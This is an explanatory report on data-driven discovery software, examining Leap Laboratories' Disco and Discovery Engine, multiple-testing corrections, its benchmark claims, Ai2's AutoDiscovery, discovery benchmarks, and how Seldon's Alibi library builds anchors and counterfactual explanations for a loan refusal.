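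Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that fitting a model first is worthwhile. They trained a single decision tree to divide the data into regions, each with a fairly uniform distribution of the target, and then chose the combination of regions that differed most from the whole. They tested their method against four existing ones on hold-out data from 19 datasets, using five minimum group sizes, and it did best in 78 of the 95 comparisons. Some of those wins were easy because a competing method scored zero if it returned no group of the required size. This happened least at the smallest size, 50 rows, where their method still did best on 14 of the 19 datasets.

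This supports the general idea behind the Discovery Engine, but it doesn't show that a neural network is necessary. A single decision tree beat SyFlow, which learns its rules by gradient descent, the way a neural network learns its weights. SyFlow gives each condition soft boundaries, adjusts them slightly at every training step, and ends up with ordinary ranges. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) uses the same technique to find groups in which two populations differ, with rules such as an age between 36 and 63 combined with high cholesterol.

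Free software can do much of this work. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open-source tool that finds the groups for which a classifier does especially well or badly. It combines a fast exhaustive search with significance tests and an adjustment for redundant patterns. Leap tells customers that they can't replicate Disco by writing code in pandas, the standard Python library for tables. That may be true, but subgroup discovery software would be a fairer comparison, and it is missing from Leap's list of alternatives, which includes data profilers, packages that train predictive models automatically, and chatbots.

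### Testing ten patterns at once

Software that tries thousands of rules will find some that look impressive by luck. *Tempo* (2025), a paper on a tool that helps data scientists and other experts build models together, warns of this problem in subgroup searches. The usual remedy is to search for rules in one part of the data and test them in another. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) recommends this for rules taken from a fitted model, and Leap does the same in Disco.

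A pattern that comes from a quirk of the training rows will usually disappear in the hold-out data, but it can also appear there by chance. A pattern's p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the conditions made no difference. Scientists often accept a pattern if its p-value is below 0.05. If Disco tested ten worthless patterns independently at that threshold, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

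The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure deals with this by controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with the threshold (k/m) × q, where *q* is the FDR the user will tolerate. It then keeps every pattern up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

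Suppose ten patterns reach the hold-out test, and the user will accept an FDR of 5%. The thresholds then rise in steps of 0.005.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Adjusted p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Keep |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.020 | Keep |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.040 | Keep |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.045 | Keep |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.060 | Drop |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.030 to 0.050 | above 0.2 | Drop |

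Five patterns pass the usual test, and four still pass after the correction. The adjusted p-value shows the same result another way. For the fifth pattern it is 0.03 × 10/5 = 0.06, which is just too high. Disco returns both the raw and the adjusted p-value for each pattern.

Leap says it corrects for multiple testing with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, according to copies of its documentation on Glama and in Project Awesome's *Disco*. This seems to be an improvement on 2025, when Foxabbott and colleagues gave p-values for their patterns without mentioning a correction or a hold-out test. They compared the rows matching each pattern with the whole dataset, using a z-test for yes-or-no targets and the rank-based Mann-Whitney test for numerical ones.

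If Disco still uses those tests, a low p-value doesn't show that every condition in a pattern matters. Suppose 30% of low-income borrowers default, against 10% overall, and owning a dog makes no difference. The pattern "low income and owns a dog" would still get a low p-value. Leap's instructions for displaying results include a plot for each condition alone beside the plot for all of them together, so an attentive user could notice that owning a dog adds nothing.

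Leap doesn't say which test Disco uses now, or whether the hold-out rows used to test the patterns are separate from those used to help choose the model. If they are the same rows, the p-values will be somewhat lower than they should be.

The crop example doesn't settle the matter, because its figures don't fit together. Its raw p-value is 0.0004, but the matching rows averaged 2.2 tonnes above the overall mean, and the standard deviation of all yields was 2.1. Even if only a fifth of the 847 rows were in the hold-out data, their average would be more than 13 standard errors above the mean, and an ordinary test would give a p-value with about 40 zeros after the decimal point. The hold-out set may have been tiny, the test may have been unusual, or someone may have tidied the numbers for the documentation, although Leap calls the example real output.

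The correction also applies to only one run at a time. A customer who ran Disco on 20 target columns would get 20 separately corrected lists. If there were no real patterns to find and the runs were independent, the chance that at least one list contained a false pattern could still be as high as 64%.

### Deciding what is new

Disco can also check whether a pattern has already been published. It uses a language model to search the academic literature by meaning and label each pattern "novel" or "confirmatory", with an explanation and citations. Public runs always include this check. In private runs it is off by default and costs extra.

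Without it, according to Leap's package page for Disco, the tool doesn't assess novelty and marks every pattern as confirmatory, whether or not it is new. Leap's sample code prints only the patterns marked novel, so a customer who switched that code to a private run and changed nothing else would get an empty list, however good the patterns were.

The language model also affects the patterns themselves. Foxabbott and colleagues wrote that Leap used language models only after validating the patterns, but in Disco they also help clean the data. Without them, the software may treat the months 1 to 12 as unrelated categories instead of a sequence, which changes what the model trained on the data can learn and what kind of condition a pattern can contain.

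Even with the language model, "novel" means only that the search found no matching paper. In *scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, Leap warns that AI literature tools can miss papers behind paywalls or in other languages, and retrieve and summarise with only 80–90% accuracy.

The FDR for the full list can also understate the share of novel patterns that are false. Suppose Disco reports 100 patterns over several runs, of which five are false, and labels 80 confirmatory and 20 novel. A false pattern is unlikely to match a published finding, so most or all of the five will probably be among the 20. Up to a quarter of the novel patterns would then be false, compared with 5% of the full list. Leap tells users that the novel patterns are "what you came for", which directs them to the part of the list where false patterns are probably most common.

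### Columns that give the answer away

Some columns will ruin the analysis unless the user removes them first. If the lender's table includes the amount it wrote off on each loan, the model will learn that borrowers with a write-off defaulted. Statistical tests can't reject this pattern, because write-offs follow defaults, so it would also hold in the hold-out data with a tiny p-value. The model may also miss real findings about income or debts, since it can already predict default perfectly from the write-off column.

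Leap Laboratories calls removing such columns the most important step for getting meaningful results. In one of its examples, which uses reports of medicines' side effects, the target is whether a reaction was serious. The user must exclude the column for death, since a fatal reaction is serious by definition. If the target is profit, the user must exclude revenue and cost, which together determine it. Leap also tells users to remove patient numbers and other identifiers, and columns that can be calculated from others, such as body mass index when height and weight are in the table.

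The software leaves these choices to the user, or to the user's AI agent, because they depend on what the columns mean. Some are difficult. A missed payment in the month before a default, for example, might be a useful warning sign or just the first stage of the default.

### Prices, and customers that are AI agents

Public runs are free, and the price of a private one depends on the size of the file and the settings. Leap's example is a table of 10.5 megabytes with 25 columns, which takes 55 credits, or $5.50 at ten cents a credit. The documentation in Glama gives these plans:

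| Plan | Monthly price | Monthly credits |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10 |
| Researcher | $49 | 500 |
| Team | $199 | 2,000 |

The Researcher plan would cover nine runs like the one in the example, while the free plan wouldn't cover any. An apparently older copy in Project Awesome lists the same prices but only 50 and 200 credits for the paid plans. Those plans would have been poor value, since 50 credits cost $5 separately. Leap has either multiplied the allowances by ten or corrected a mistake.

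At the newer figures, a subscription saves only a dollar a month compared with buying the same credits in packs, so subscribers are mainly paying for other features. Leap hides some patterns from free accounts, telling them how many they are missing, and offers faster processing to those who upgrade. The Team plan also includes five seats. Private runs can use a greater "analysis depth", which Leap says finds more patterns, while public runs stay at the default depth of 2. Leap doesn't define depth beyond saying that the maximum is the number of columns minus two.

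Leap also sells directly to AI agents through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. *Disco*, an entry in Smithery's directory of such tools, lists 14 functions. Besides uploading a table and fetching the results, an agent can open an account, subscribe to a plan and buy credits. It needs only an email address to start, though a person may have to read out a six-digit code. To pay, it registers a card with the payment company Stripe without opening a browser.

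Leap's instructions to these agents are partly a sales pitch. The company tells them to run Disco before anything else ("Never begin with your own data analysis"), mention any hidden patterns and explain how to upgrade. But it also requires them to show the user an estimate and wait for approval before a private run.

It also tells agents to ask whether a run should be public or private. Runs are public by default, and Leap's documentation warns that public runs publish the data as well as the report. An agent that didn't ask could publish a hospital's or bank's confidential data.

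## Does the Discovery Engine find anything new, and could an AI agent find it too?

Leap's main public test of the Discovery Engine is the July 2025 paper by Foxabbott and colleagues, who ran it on data from five published studies. Other researchers had already trained models on each dataset and published their scores, which Leap used for comparison. Leap reported that the engine "consistently matches or surpasses" those models, and that it took only a few hours to do work that had taken the original researchers weeks or months. The time comparison overstates the engine's advantage a little, since the original researchers also had to choose a question and decide which data to use.

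### Twenty-two targets

The table gives the paper's main scores. R² is the share of the variation in the target that a model's predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The root mean square error (RMSE) is roughly the size of a typical prediction error, in the target's units.

| Study | Measure | Earlier model | Leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 |
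| Concrete strength | RMSE (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 |
| Climate beliefs | Mean R², 4 targets | 0.468 | 0.485 |
| Ozone | Mean R², 15 targets | 0.535 | 0.653 |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 |

The five studies had 22 targets between them. Leap scored better on 19 and worse on three (two about climate and one about ozone), so its claim is true of the averages but not of every target.

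The ozone result is the most convincing. Leap won on 14 of the 15 targets, usually by about 0.1. One target, where Leap scored 0.61 and the best earlier score was 0.12, accounts for more than a quarter of the average gain, but without it Leap would still lead by an average of 0.09. The hearing loss result is effectively a tie. The gap in accuracy is 0.002, which is about one person if a fifth of the study's 2,814 participants were in the test set.

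The climate average mixes two kinds of score. One of the four targets was people's willingness to share pro-climate information on social media. The earlier model's 0.74 on this target is a classification accuracy (the share of people it classified correctly) in the text of the paper but an R² in the table, and Leap averaged it with three real R² values. Without that target, the averages are 0.403 for Leap and 0.377 for the earlier model. Leap scored higher on belief in climate change (0.63 against 0.57) and on a task that measured actual effort for the environment (0.14 against 0.10), and slightly lower on support for climate policy (0.44 against 0.46).

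Leap did worse on another measure, AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. For hepatitis C, Leap's AUC was 0.977 against the earlier model's 0.990, and for hearing loss it was 0.895 against 0.947. The hearing-loss gap is large, and a clinic deciding whom to test first would care more about how well a model ranks people by risk than about its accuracy.

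But Leap may have understated its models' performance here. Its AUCs are almost identical to its accuracies, which suggests that they come from the models' final yes-or-no answers instead of their risk scores. An AUC calculated that way is just the average of the share of positive cases the model gets right and the share of negative ones. For hearing loss, Leap's other published scores imply that these shares were about 92.5% and 86.6%, which average to 0.895, the AUC in the paper. The hepatitis figures fit too. If this is what happened, the models' real AUCs are probably higher, and the published numbers can't show which model ranks patients better.

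### A tenfold improvement in concrete

The result on concrete looks impressive. Leap's neural network had an error of 0.28 megapascals (MPa), compared with about 3.26 MPa for the earlier model, an ensemble of decision trees. It is also prominent, because Rumbelow used a dataset on concrete to demonstrate the engine's dashboard, according to Summify.

An error of 0.28 MPa is hard to believe, though. *Improving forecasting of concrete strength using advanced machine learning methods*, by another group, reports an error of 3.25 MPa for its best model, almost the same as for the model Leap beat. Two test cylinders from one batch will typically differ by more than 0.28 MPa, so a model with that error would have to predict strength more precisely than a laboratory can measure it.

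A mix-up over units would explain the number. Software often rescales a target before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation *s*. The model's errors then come out in standard deviations, and somebody has to convert them back:

error in MPa = 0.28 × *s*

In the best-known public collection of concrete tests, *s* is about 17 MPa, which would make Leap's error about 4.8 MPa. The other group's figures suggest a smaller *s*. Its model had a mean squared error of 10.5 and an R² of 0.94, so the variance was about 10.5 / (1 − 0.94) = 175 and *s* was about 13 MPa. Leap's error would then be 3.7 MPa. Both estimates are higher than the other model's error of 3.26 MPa, and Leap's model would be more accurate only if *s* were below 11.6 MPa.

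This is a conjecture, but it implies a much more ordinary R². An error of 0.28 standard deviations corresponds to an R² of 1 − 0.28², or 0.92, close to the other group's 0.94. An error of 0.28 MPa with a spread of 17 MPa would mean an R² of 0.9997. Leap could settle the question by publishing the R² for concrete, which the paper leaves out.

The answer also affects Leap's claims about concrete itself. In the earlier model, the most influential variables were the concrete's age, its water-to-cement ratio, its slag content and its water content. Leap's top three were the ratio of aggregate (sand and gravel) to cement, the ratio of coarse to fine aggregate, and slag. Foxabbott and colleagues wrote that the difference was unsurprising, because their more accurate model had learned things the earlier one had missed. If their model was really no better, the difference is just the Rashomon effect,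 and Leap's ranking would be the odder of the two, because it leaves age out of the top three even though concrete goes on hardening for weeks after it is poured.

### Old news and possible news

Prediction scores test only half of the engine, the model training, which plenty of free software can also do. Leap's selling point is the patterns the engine finds. Foxabbott and colleagues showed one or two patterns for each study and said the engine had returned many more, so the ones shown are presumably among the better ones.

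Three of the five studies produced patterns that scientists already knew or could easily explain. Concrete is weak if it has very little slag and an aggregate-to-cement ratio between 9.9 and 11.1, which the paper says fits established materials science. Ozone is high in warm climates with a lot of nitrous oxide overhead, and the paper cites existing work that explains why. Middle-aged people have less hearing loss if they have little lead in their blood or take in a lot of vitamin E, and the original hearing study had already linked both to hearing. These rediscoveries suggest that the engine isn't producing nonsense, but customers probably wouldn't pay much for them.

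That leaves the liver enzymes and the climate sceptics. The reversal in hepatitis risk occurs when the enzyme ALP is between 50 and 66 units per litre and the enzyme AST is in the top fifth of the sample. The paper calls this a "potential unknown interaction". Blood samples from new patients would be a cheap way to test it, but the paper reports no such test.

The evidence for the climate pattern is weaker than its p-value suggests. Everyone in a country has the same climate risk value, and the top tenth of 55 countries is only five or six countries. Of the 4,635 people surveyed, perhaps 50 lived in those countries and had very low trust in science. The statistical test treats these people as independent, although people in one country share a government, newspapers and probably a translation of the questionnaire. Any of these could have produced the result. The idea is also not entirely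 new, since Leap cites earlier work in Canada and Australia that found more scepticism in riskier areas.

### Manganese and the shape of roots

One of Leap's findings did lead to an experiment. Leap worked with plant biologists, mainly at the Salk Institute in California and the University of Montpellier, on the roots of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that geneticists use as a model plant. *Growth Cost and Transport Efficiency Tradeoffs Define Root System Optimization* (Faizi, Mehta and colleagues, posted in July 2025) describes the work. Four of its authors are from Leap.

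A plant has to carry water and nutrients from its root tips to its stem, and it also has to build the roots. A separate straight root to every tip would make the journeys short but would use a lot of material. A shared, branching network uses less material and makes the journeys longer. The biologists treated each root system as a compromise that minimises

α × (total root length) + (1 − α) × (total travel distance)

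where the travel distance is the sum of the distances along the roots from the base of the stem to each tip. If α is 0, only short journeys matter, and if it is 1, only saving material does. Somebody traces each photographed root system on screen, and their software then finds the α that fits it best. For *Arabidopsis* on agar plates the average was 0.004, so these plants strongly favour quick transport.

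The team measured more than 10,000 plants, including several mutants, under 27 combinations of nutrients and genes. The Leap staff averaged the measurements over groups of about 15 plants and trained a small neural network to predict α. They had first tried the engine on total root length, which biologists already understand well. Its results correctly showed that roots get longer with age, that plants moved to low nitrogen grow longer roots, and that the double mutant *hy5/chl1-5* has short ones. But it put the peak length at day 20 rather than day 21, the last day, probably because the data included few plants that old.

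For α, the engine picked out the plant's age, the same double mutant, and manganese. Plants that spent five days without manganese and then moved to a high dose had especially low α. The biologists then found that α fell as manganese rose across eight treatments. Magnesium, nitrogen and phosphorus showed no such trend.

The evidence here is better than for most patterns because the biologists set the manganese levels themselves, so the plants with more manganese didn't just happen to grow in better soil. However, the confirmation seems to have come from the same plants in which the engine found the pattern. Faizi and colleagues write that the engine validates its patterns "on the original dataset", which is a weaker check than the hold-out test Leap now promises for Disco.

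The new experiment used two other mutants, each lacking a protein that carries manganese into the root. One of them is known to have less manganese in its roots than normal plants do. If manganese inside the root changes the root's shape, that mutant should have had a different α. This was the first prediction based on the pattern that anyone tested on new plants, and it failed. "To our surprise", the biologists wrote, neither mutant's α differed from that of normal plants. They still think that manganese outside the root matters. They could be right, because a plant might sense manganese in its surroundings, or one transporter might make up for the loss of the other.

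Leap makes a bigger claim for this finding. Its startup-contest entry on the AI Conference site claims a "novel combination of genotype and nutrient profile that dramatically improves root structures", and according to Summify, Rumbelow described a synergy between manganese and a crop's genotype. Faizi and colleagues report separate effects of manganese and the double mutant, but no synergy. Their data could hardly have shown one, because they varied manganese only for normal plants and a different mutant, *brl3-2*. *Arabidopsis* also isn't a crop, and a lower α is a trade-off rather than an improvement, because transport is faster but requires more root. Leap may have meant another analysis, but this is the published one.

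The paper also explains how the engine interprets a model more fully than Leap's own papers do. It lists four techniques: importance scores for each variable, typical examples from the training data, synthetic prototypes, and counterfactuals, which here are the smallest changes that would switch the model's output. So leap-ie's central idea appears to have survived in the new product, at least in 2025 and for neural networks. The paper doesn't explain how the software turns these results into conditions on a few variables.

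### Coastal winds and T cells

Leap's other claimed discoveries are much harder to assess. In meteorology, the contest entry claims "strong evidence disproving a foundational assumption of the field" and says that improvements in weather models are worth billions of dollars. According to Summify, the assumption is part of surface layer theory, which describes how wind and temperature change with height in the air nearest the ground, and it was false in 20% of coastal samples.

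That is a much smaller claim. The theory was worked out for flat, uniform surfaces, so a meteorologist would expect it to fail in places like a coast, where smooth water meets rough land. A map of exactly where and when it fails could still help somebody planning an offshore wind farm. It also matters whether the 20% are separate places or certain hours at many places, which is unclear because Summify uses both "samples" and "locations". Neither account names a meteorologist who has checked the result.

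Summify is the only source for the immunology claim. T cells are immune cells that recognise their targets through receptors, some of which react to tumours. The engine reportedly found new markers that predict which receptors will. A laboratory could easily test this by sorting T cells by the marker and exposing both groups to tumour cells. But Summify's machine-written account leaves out what the markers are, who supplied the data and whether anyone has tried this test. The contest entry includes only two discoveries, the roots and the weather, so the immunology result may have come later.

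### From the model to the world

Even a pattern that holds in hold-out data may not help a farmer, as with the humid fields in sheltered valleys. Suppose half of a region's fields lie in valleys and yield 9 tonnes per hectare, and the other half lie on hills and yield 6. Humidity itself makes no difference to the yield, but 80% of the valley fields are humid and only 20% of the hill fields are. Then:

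| Fields | Calculation | Mean yield |
|---|---|---|
| Humid | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 | 8.4 |
| Dry | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 | 6.6 |
| All, if a farmer made every field humid | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 | 7.5 |

Humid fields yield 1.8 tonnes more than dry ones in both the training data and the hold-out data, yet making every field humid would leave the average yield at 7.5 tonnes. Statisticians write the first row as E[*y* | humid] and the last as E[*y* | do(humid)], where "do" means that somebody intervenes. If the data include a column for valleys and hills, an analyst can compare humid and dry fields within each group and see that humidity has no effect on yield. Without that column, no software can tell this from the data alone.

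The commenter on the forum LessWrong who doubted that Leap's models reflect reality pointed out that models often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. A model that had learned real causes should do better on such inputs.

The objection matters most for the customers Leap talks about most, companies that want to know which material to make or which crop to breed. It matters less for a lender that only wants to predict defaults, because the lender can use a correlation for as long as it holds. It also matters less for the root biologists, who had run an experiment and so could draw causal conclusions from their data.

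The commenter suggested several checks. One was to add a false predictor, a column that is correlated with the target but can't have caused it because it was generated afterwards. If the software reports that column as important, its results aren't capturing causes. A lender could use the number of reminder letters it sent to each borrower. Disco would surely report, correctly, that borrowers who got many letters defaulted more often. It would fail the check every time, and the lender would learn not to read the results as causes, but the failure wouldn't reveal a fault in the software.

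Synthetic data would be more informative, because nobody can tell from real data how much a search has missed. Leap could generate 5,000 imaginary borrowers, make three particular combinations of income, age and debt risky, and leave everything else to chance. Because Leap would have written the rules, it could count how many of the three combinations the engine found and how many false ones the engine added.

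A customer could run an even simpler check by shuffling the target column, so that each borrower gets somebody else's outcome. Any pattern the tool then finds is false, so a tool that controls false discoveries properly should usually report none. Each run would cost $5.50 for a table like the one in Leap's price example.

The commenter also recommended repeating the analysis with different models and on different parts of the data, and checking whether the model still responds sensibly to extreme inputs. Leap's benchmark came out a few weeks after the post that drew these comments, and it includes none of these checks.

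### The case against language models

A customer who wants patterns from a table could also ask an AI agent for them, but Leap argues against this. In its contest entry, Leap says that language models learn from the same unreliable papers as scientists, and so "inherit and amplify" the problems of science. According to Summify, Rumbelow thinks language models tend to invent results and overgeneralise when given raw scientific data without specialised tools. *The Discovery Engine* describes Leap's approach as "free of bias and assumptions" and presents it as an alternative to systems driven by language models. Leap's product text, as copied in RNWY's directory of AI tools, tells customers that they can't get the same results by asking a language model to look at a spreadsheet.

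The argument about the literature is the strongest. A language model asked for ideas about hearing loss will suggest lead and vitamin E because people have written about them. It is unlikely to suggest an ALP between 50 and 66 combined with a high AST, because nobody has written about that combination. A search that starts from the data can find combinations that no one would think to ask about. But it still makes assumptions, because every type of model finds some shapes of pattern more easily than others, and Disco itself now uses language models to help clean the data.

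The argument about invented results is weaker than it used to be. It applies to a chatbot that reads a column of numbers and comments on them, but an agent usually writes a program, runs it on the whole table and reads the output. Leap is probably right that a few lines of pandas won't replace Disco, but an agent can also install free software for subgroup discovery, train the same tree ensembles that won three of Leap's five comparisons, and correct its p-values.

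### AutoDiscovery

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, has built an agent for this job. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) announced it in February with a claim close to Leap's, that every dataset holds findings nobody has looked for yet. By the end of May, researchers in fields from oncology to music cognition had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses.

AutoDiscovery works in the opposite direction from Disco. It starts with a hypothesis in words, such as "well-paid borrowers with large debts default more than poorly paid ones". A language model estimates how likely this is to be true. The system then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data, and the model makes a new estimate in the light of the result. The more the estimate moves, the more surprising the finding. In its simplest form, with *p* as the probability before the test and *q*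 as the probability after it, the surprise is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

If the estimate rises from 20% to 80%, the surprise is 0.83. If it rises from 60% to 80%, the surprise is only 0.09.

The system uses these scores to decide what to try next, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, with each new one based on an earlier one, and spends most of its effort on branches that have already produced surprises. It also occasionally returns to neglected branches in case they produce surprises too.

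The developers tested AutoDiscovery on 21 real datasets. It produced between 5% and 29% more findings that surprised the language model than competing methods with the same budget. That comparison favours AutoDiscovery, which was built to maximise this score. The test with human experts means more, and about two-thirds of AutoDiscovery's discoveries also surprised experts in the field. Leap has never reported how many of its engine's patterns an independent expert found surprising.

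Maximising surprise is risky, though, because wrong results can also surprise an expert. A bug in the agent's code can produce one, and so can chance. New accounts came with 500 free credits, each of which paid for one hypothesis. If all 500 hypotheses were false and each had a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, about 25 would pass, and the most surprising of them would rank highest. Disco's "novel" label has a similar weakness, but Disco at least corrects for the number of patterns in a run.

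Ai2 was hard to beat on price. It offered early access, with the free credits, until the end of July 2026, while Leap's free plan includes only a dollar's worth of credits a month. Leap also has to compete with much richer companies, such as the American startup Periodic Labs, which began in 2025 with $300 million to build AI scientists for physics and materials research.

### How to test a discoverer

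It is difficult to measure whether a system can discover things, because there is no known answer to check a new finding against. Researchers published several attempts in 2026. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) turns 40 peer-reviewed studies from ten sciences into "blind" tasks, in which an agent gets the raw data without the answer. The paper argues that people confuse the ability to carry out an analysis with the ability to decide independently what in the data deserves a claim. Tests in which an agent reproduces a known result mostly measure the first. Leap's benchmark has the same limitation, because it measures how well a model predicts a target someone else chose.

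Blind tasks also have a weakness, because a recent language model may well have been trained on the 40 studies, which appeared between 2018 and 2024. An agent could then appear to discover a finding that it partly recalls from training. Leap trains Disco's models from scratch, so they couldn't recall the findings, although the language models around them could.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) avoids the problem by generating its test data from structural causal models, sets of equations that compute each variable from its causes. The organisers can therefore check a claimed effect by changing one variable in the equations and seeing what happens to the others, which nobody can do with the humid fields. They can also count how many of the built-in mechanisms an agent has found. The paper warns that future tests will need new mechanisms, not just fresh data from equations that are already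 public. This design is close to the synthetic test that the LessWrong commenter wanted from Leap.

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims at new scientific insights, and its team includes chemists, geophysicists and astrophysicists as well as computer scientists. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has also taken an interest. *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, by Rowstron and Chadha, covers systems that also control a laboratory. Such a system proposes a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment, studies the results and starts again. It could have grown the mutant plants itself and then investigated why they looked normal. Disco produces a list of patterns, and somebody else has to do the experiment.

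No public test seems to have compared Disco with an agent on the same data, so nobody can say yet whether Disco finds things that a good agent would miss. Researchers could test this simply by giving one agent a table with planted patterns and access to Disco, giving another copy of the agent the same table and free subgroup software, and counting the real and false patterns that each reports. They would need many runs, because an agent's results can vary widely between attempts. Leap could also learn something from its customers' agents if it let them try the data themselves first, which it currently instructs them never to do.

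## How do Seldon's Alibi libraries explain a prediction?

Leap trains its own models, but Seldon has to explain whatever model a customer is already running, so it built a library of many methods. Klaise and colleagues described eight of them in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021, and Alibi Explain's documentation now lists 16. Which method to use depends on what the user wants to know and how much of the model the software can access.

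### What each method needs

The table sorts the main methods by the access they require, following Seldon's *Introduction* to the library.

| Access | Method | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | Permutation importance | A ranking of the input variables for the whole model |
| Predictions only | Accumulated local effects | A graph of how the prediction changes with one variable |
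| Predictions only | Kernel SHAP | Feature attribution for one prediction |
| Predictions only | Anchors | An if-then rule for one prediction |
| Predictions only | Counterfactuals by reinforcement learning | A changed input that gets a different decision |
| Gradients | Basic, contrastive and prototype-guided counterfactuals | The same |
| The full model | Integrated gradients, Tree SHAP | Feature attribution for one prediction |
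| The full model | Similarity explanations | The training examples that the model treats as most alike |

A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input variable. If the software has access to the network, it can calculate gradients directly. Otherwise it has to estimate them by changing one variable at a time and getting a new prediction each time, which is slow. Estimation fails on ensembles of decision trees, because their output is flat between thresholds and a tiny change to an input usually has no effect. A lender that uses gradient boosting can therefore use only one of the four counterfactual methods.

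To explain a model that works on tables, anchors and Kernel SHAP need training data as well as the model's predictions, because they take realistic replacement values from that data. An outside auditor who could query the lender's model but had no customer records could make little use of either method.

### A rule that holds the decision in place

The applicant in the earlier example had a predicted default risk of 70%. Suppose she earns £22,000 and owes £15,000, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is 50% or more. An anchor for her refusal might be:

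IF income ≤ £25,000 AND debts > £12,000 THEN refuse

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced rules of this kind. An anchor has to apply to the case it explains, and the model has to give nearly all similar cases that satisfy the rule the same prediction. If *f* is the model, *x* the applicant and *z* an altered copy of her in which rule A still holds, then

prec(A) = the probability, over z drawn from D(z | A), that f(z) = f(x)

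and A is an anchor if

P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the perturbation distribution, from which Alibi draws altered copies. For tables, Alibi keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest from other rows of the dataset. The threshold τ is 0.95 by default. The δ is there because Alibi can only estimate the precision from a sample of copies.

Suppose it makes 1,000 copies and the model refuses 962 of them. The estimated precision is 96.2%, which is above 95%. If the true figure were exactly 95%, a result at least this high would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the rule narrowly passes with δ at 0.05. Ribeiro and colleagues used a stricter bound, based on a measure called KL divergence, which would require at least 1,800 copies at the same refusal rate for the rule to pass.

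Many rules can pass, so the method prefers the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of all cases that satisfy the conditions:

cov(A) = the probability, over z drawn from D, that A(z) holds

Here the coverage is 8%, so the rule applies to about 800 of every 10,000 applicants.

The £25,000 in the rule probably comes from how Alibi divides the data, not from the model. In Klaise and colleagues' example, Alibi splits each numerical variable at its quartiles before the search starts. £25,000 would then be the income that a quarter of past applicants fell below, whether or not the model's predictions change at that point. The Alan Turing Institute lists such arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations.

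### Finding the rule

As in subgroup discovery, there are usually too many possible rules to test them all. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time.

| Round | Rule | Share of copies still refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income ≤ £25,000 | 71% |
| 1 | Debts > £12,000 | 63% |
| 1 | Under five years at the address | 45% |
| 2 | Income ≤ £25,000 and under five years at the address | 78% |
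| 2 | Income ≤ £25,000 and debts > £12,000 | 96.2% |

Sampling the same number of copies for every candidate would be wasteful, because after a few dozen copies the address rule is clearly behind, while income and debts are still close. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the search for the best rule as a multi-armed bandit problem, like finding the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. At each step, the software draws one more copy for the rule with the best average so far and one for the rival whose precision could still plausibly be highest. It stops when the rival can't be better by more than a small tolerance.

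A greedy search can't undo a bad first choice, so the full version keeps several rules in each round (ten in the original experiments). It returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those that pass the precision test.

An anchor can be long. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom a model classed as earning more than $50,000, with a probability of only 57%. Almost any change to his record would have changed the prediction, so his anchor needed nine of a possible 12 conditions. In Seldon's own example, on wine quality, the anchor has four conditions and covers 3% of cases.

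### The smallest change that gets the loan

The refused applicant may care less about why she was refused than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of her application that the model would approve. Alibi's basic method searches for the input x′ that minimises

L(x′) = ( f_t(x′) − p_t )² + λ Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

where f_t is the model's probability for the decision she wants and p_t is the probability to aim for. The first term pulls the search towards approval and the second keeps x′ close to her real application. Because the second term adds up absolute changes, it favours changing a few variables over changing all of them slightly.

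Her probability of repaying is 30%, and the target might be 51%. Suppose that, near her case, each extra £1,000 of income raises the model's estimate by two percentage points, and each £1,000 less debt raises it by three. She could then gain the 21 points she needs by earning £10,500 more or owing £7,000 less.

Which of these changes is smaller depends on the units. In pounds, the change in debts is smaller. But software usually divides each variable by its standard deviation first. If that is £15,000 for income and £7,000 for debts, the changes become 0.7 for income and 1.0 for debts, so the method would select the increase in income instead, even though neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

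The result also depends on λ. If λ is very small, the search ends close to £10,500. If it is 0.1, L is lowest when her income rises by only about £2,200, which leaves her risk at 66% and her application refused. Seldon lists the need to tune λ among the method's drawbacks.

### Two answers for two readers

The anchor shows the lender's staff which other applicants the model will treat the same way. They can look up past applicants who fit the rule and ask whether refusing them was sensible. An anchor can also expose a problem with the model. In a model predicting which released prisoners would be arrested again, one of Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors included being black and being male.

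The rule is poor advice for the applicant, though. If she gets a rise to £26,000, the rule no longer applies to her, but her predicted risk is still 62% and the lender will refuse her again. An anchor gives conditions that are enough for a refusal, but doesn't show what happens when they aren't met. The counterfactual gives her a target, but it gives the staff almost no help with the next applicant, who may need a different change.

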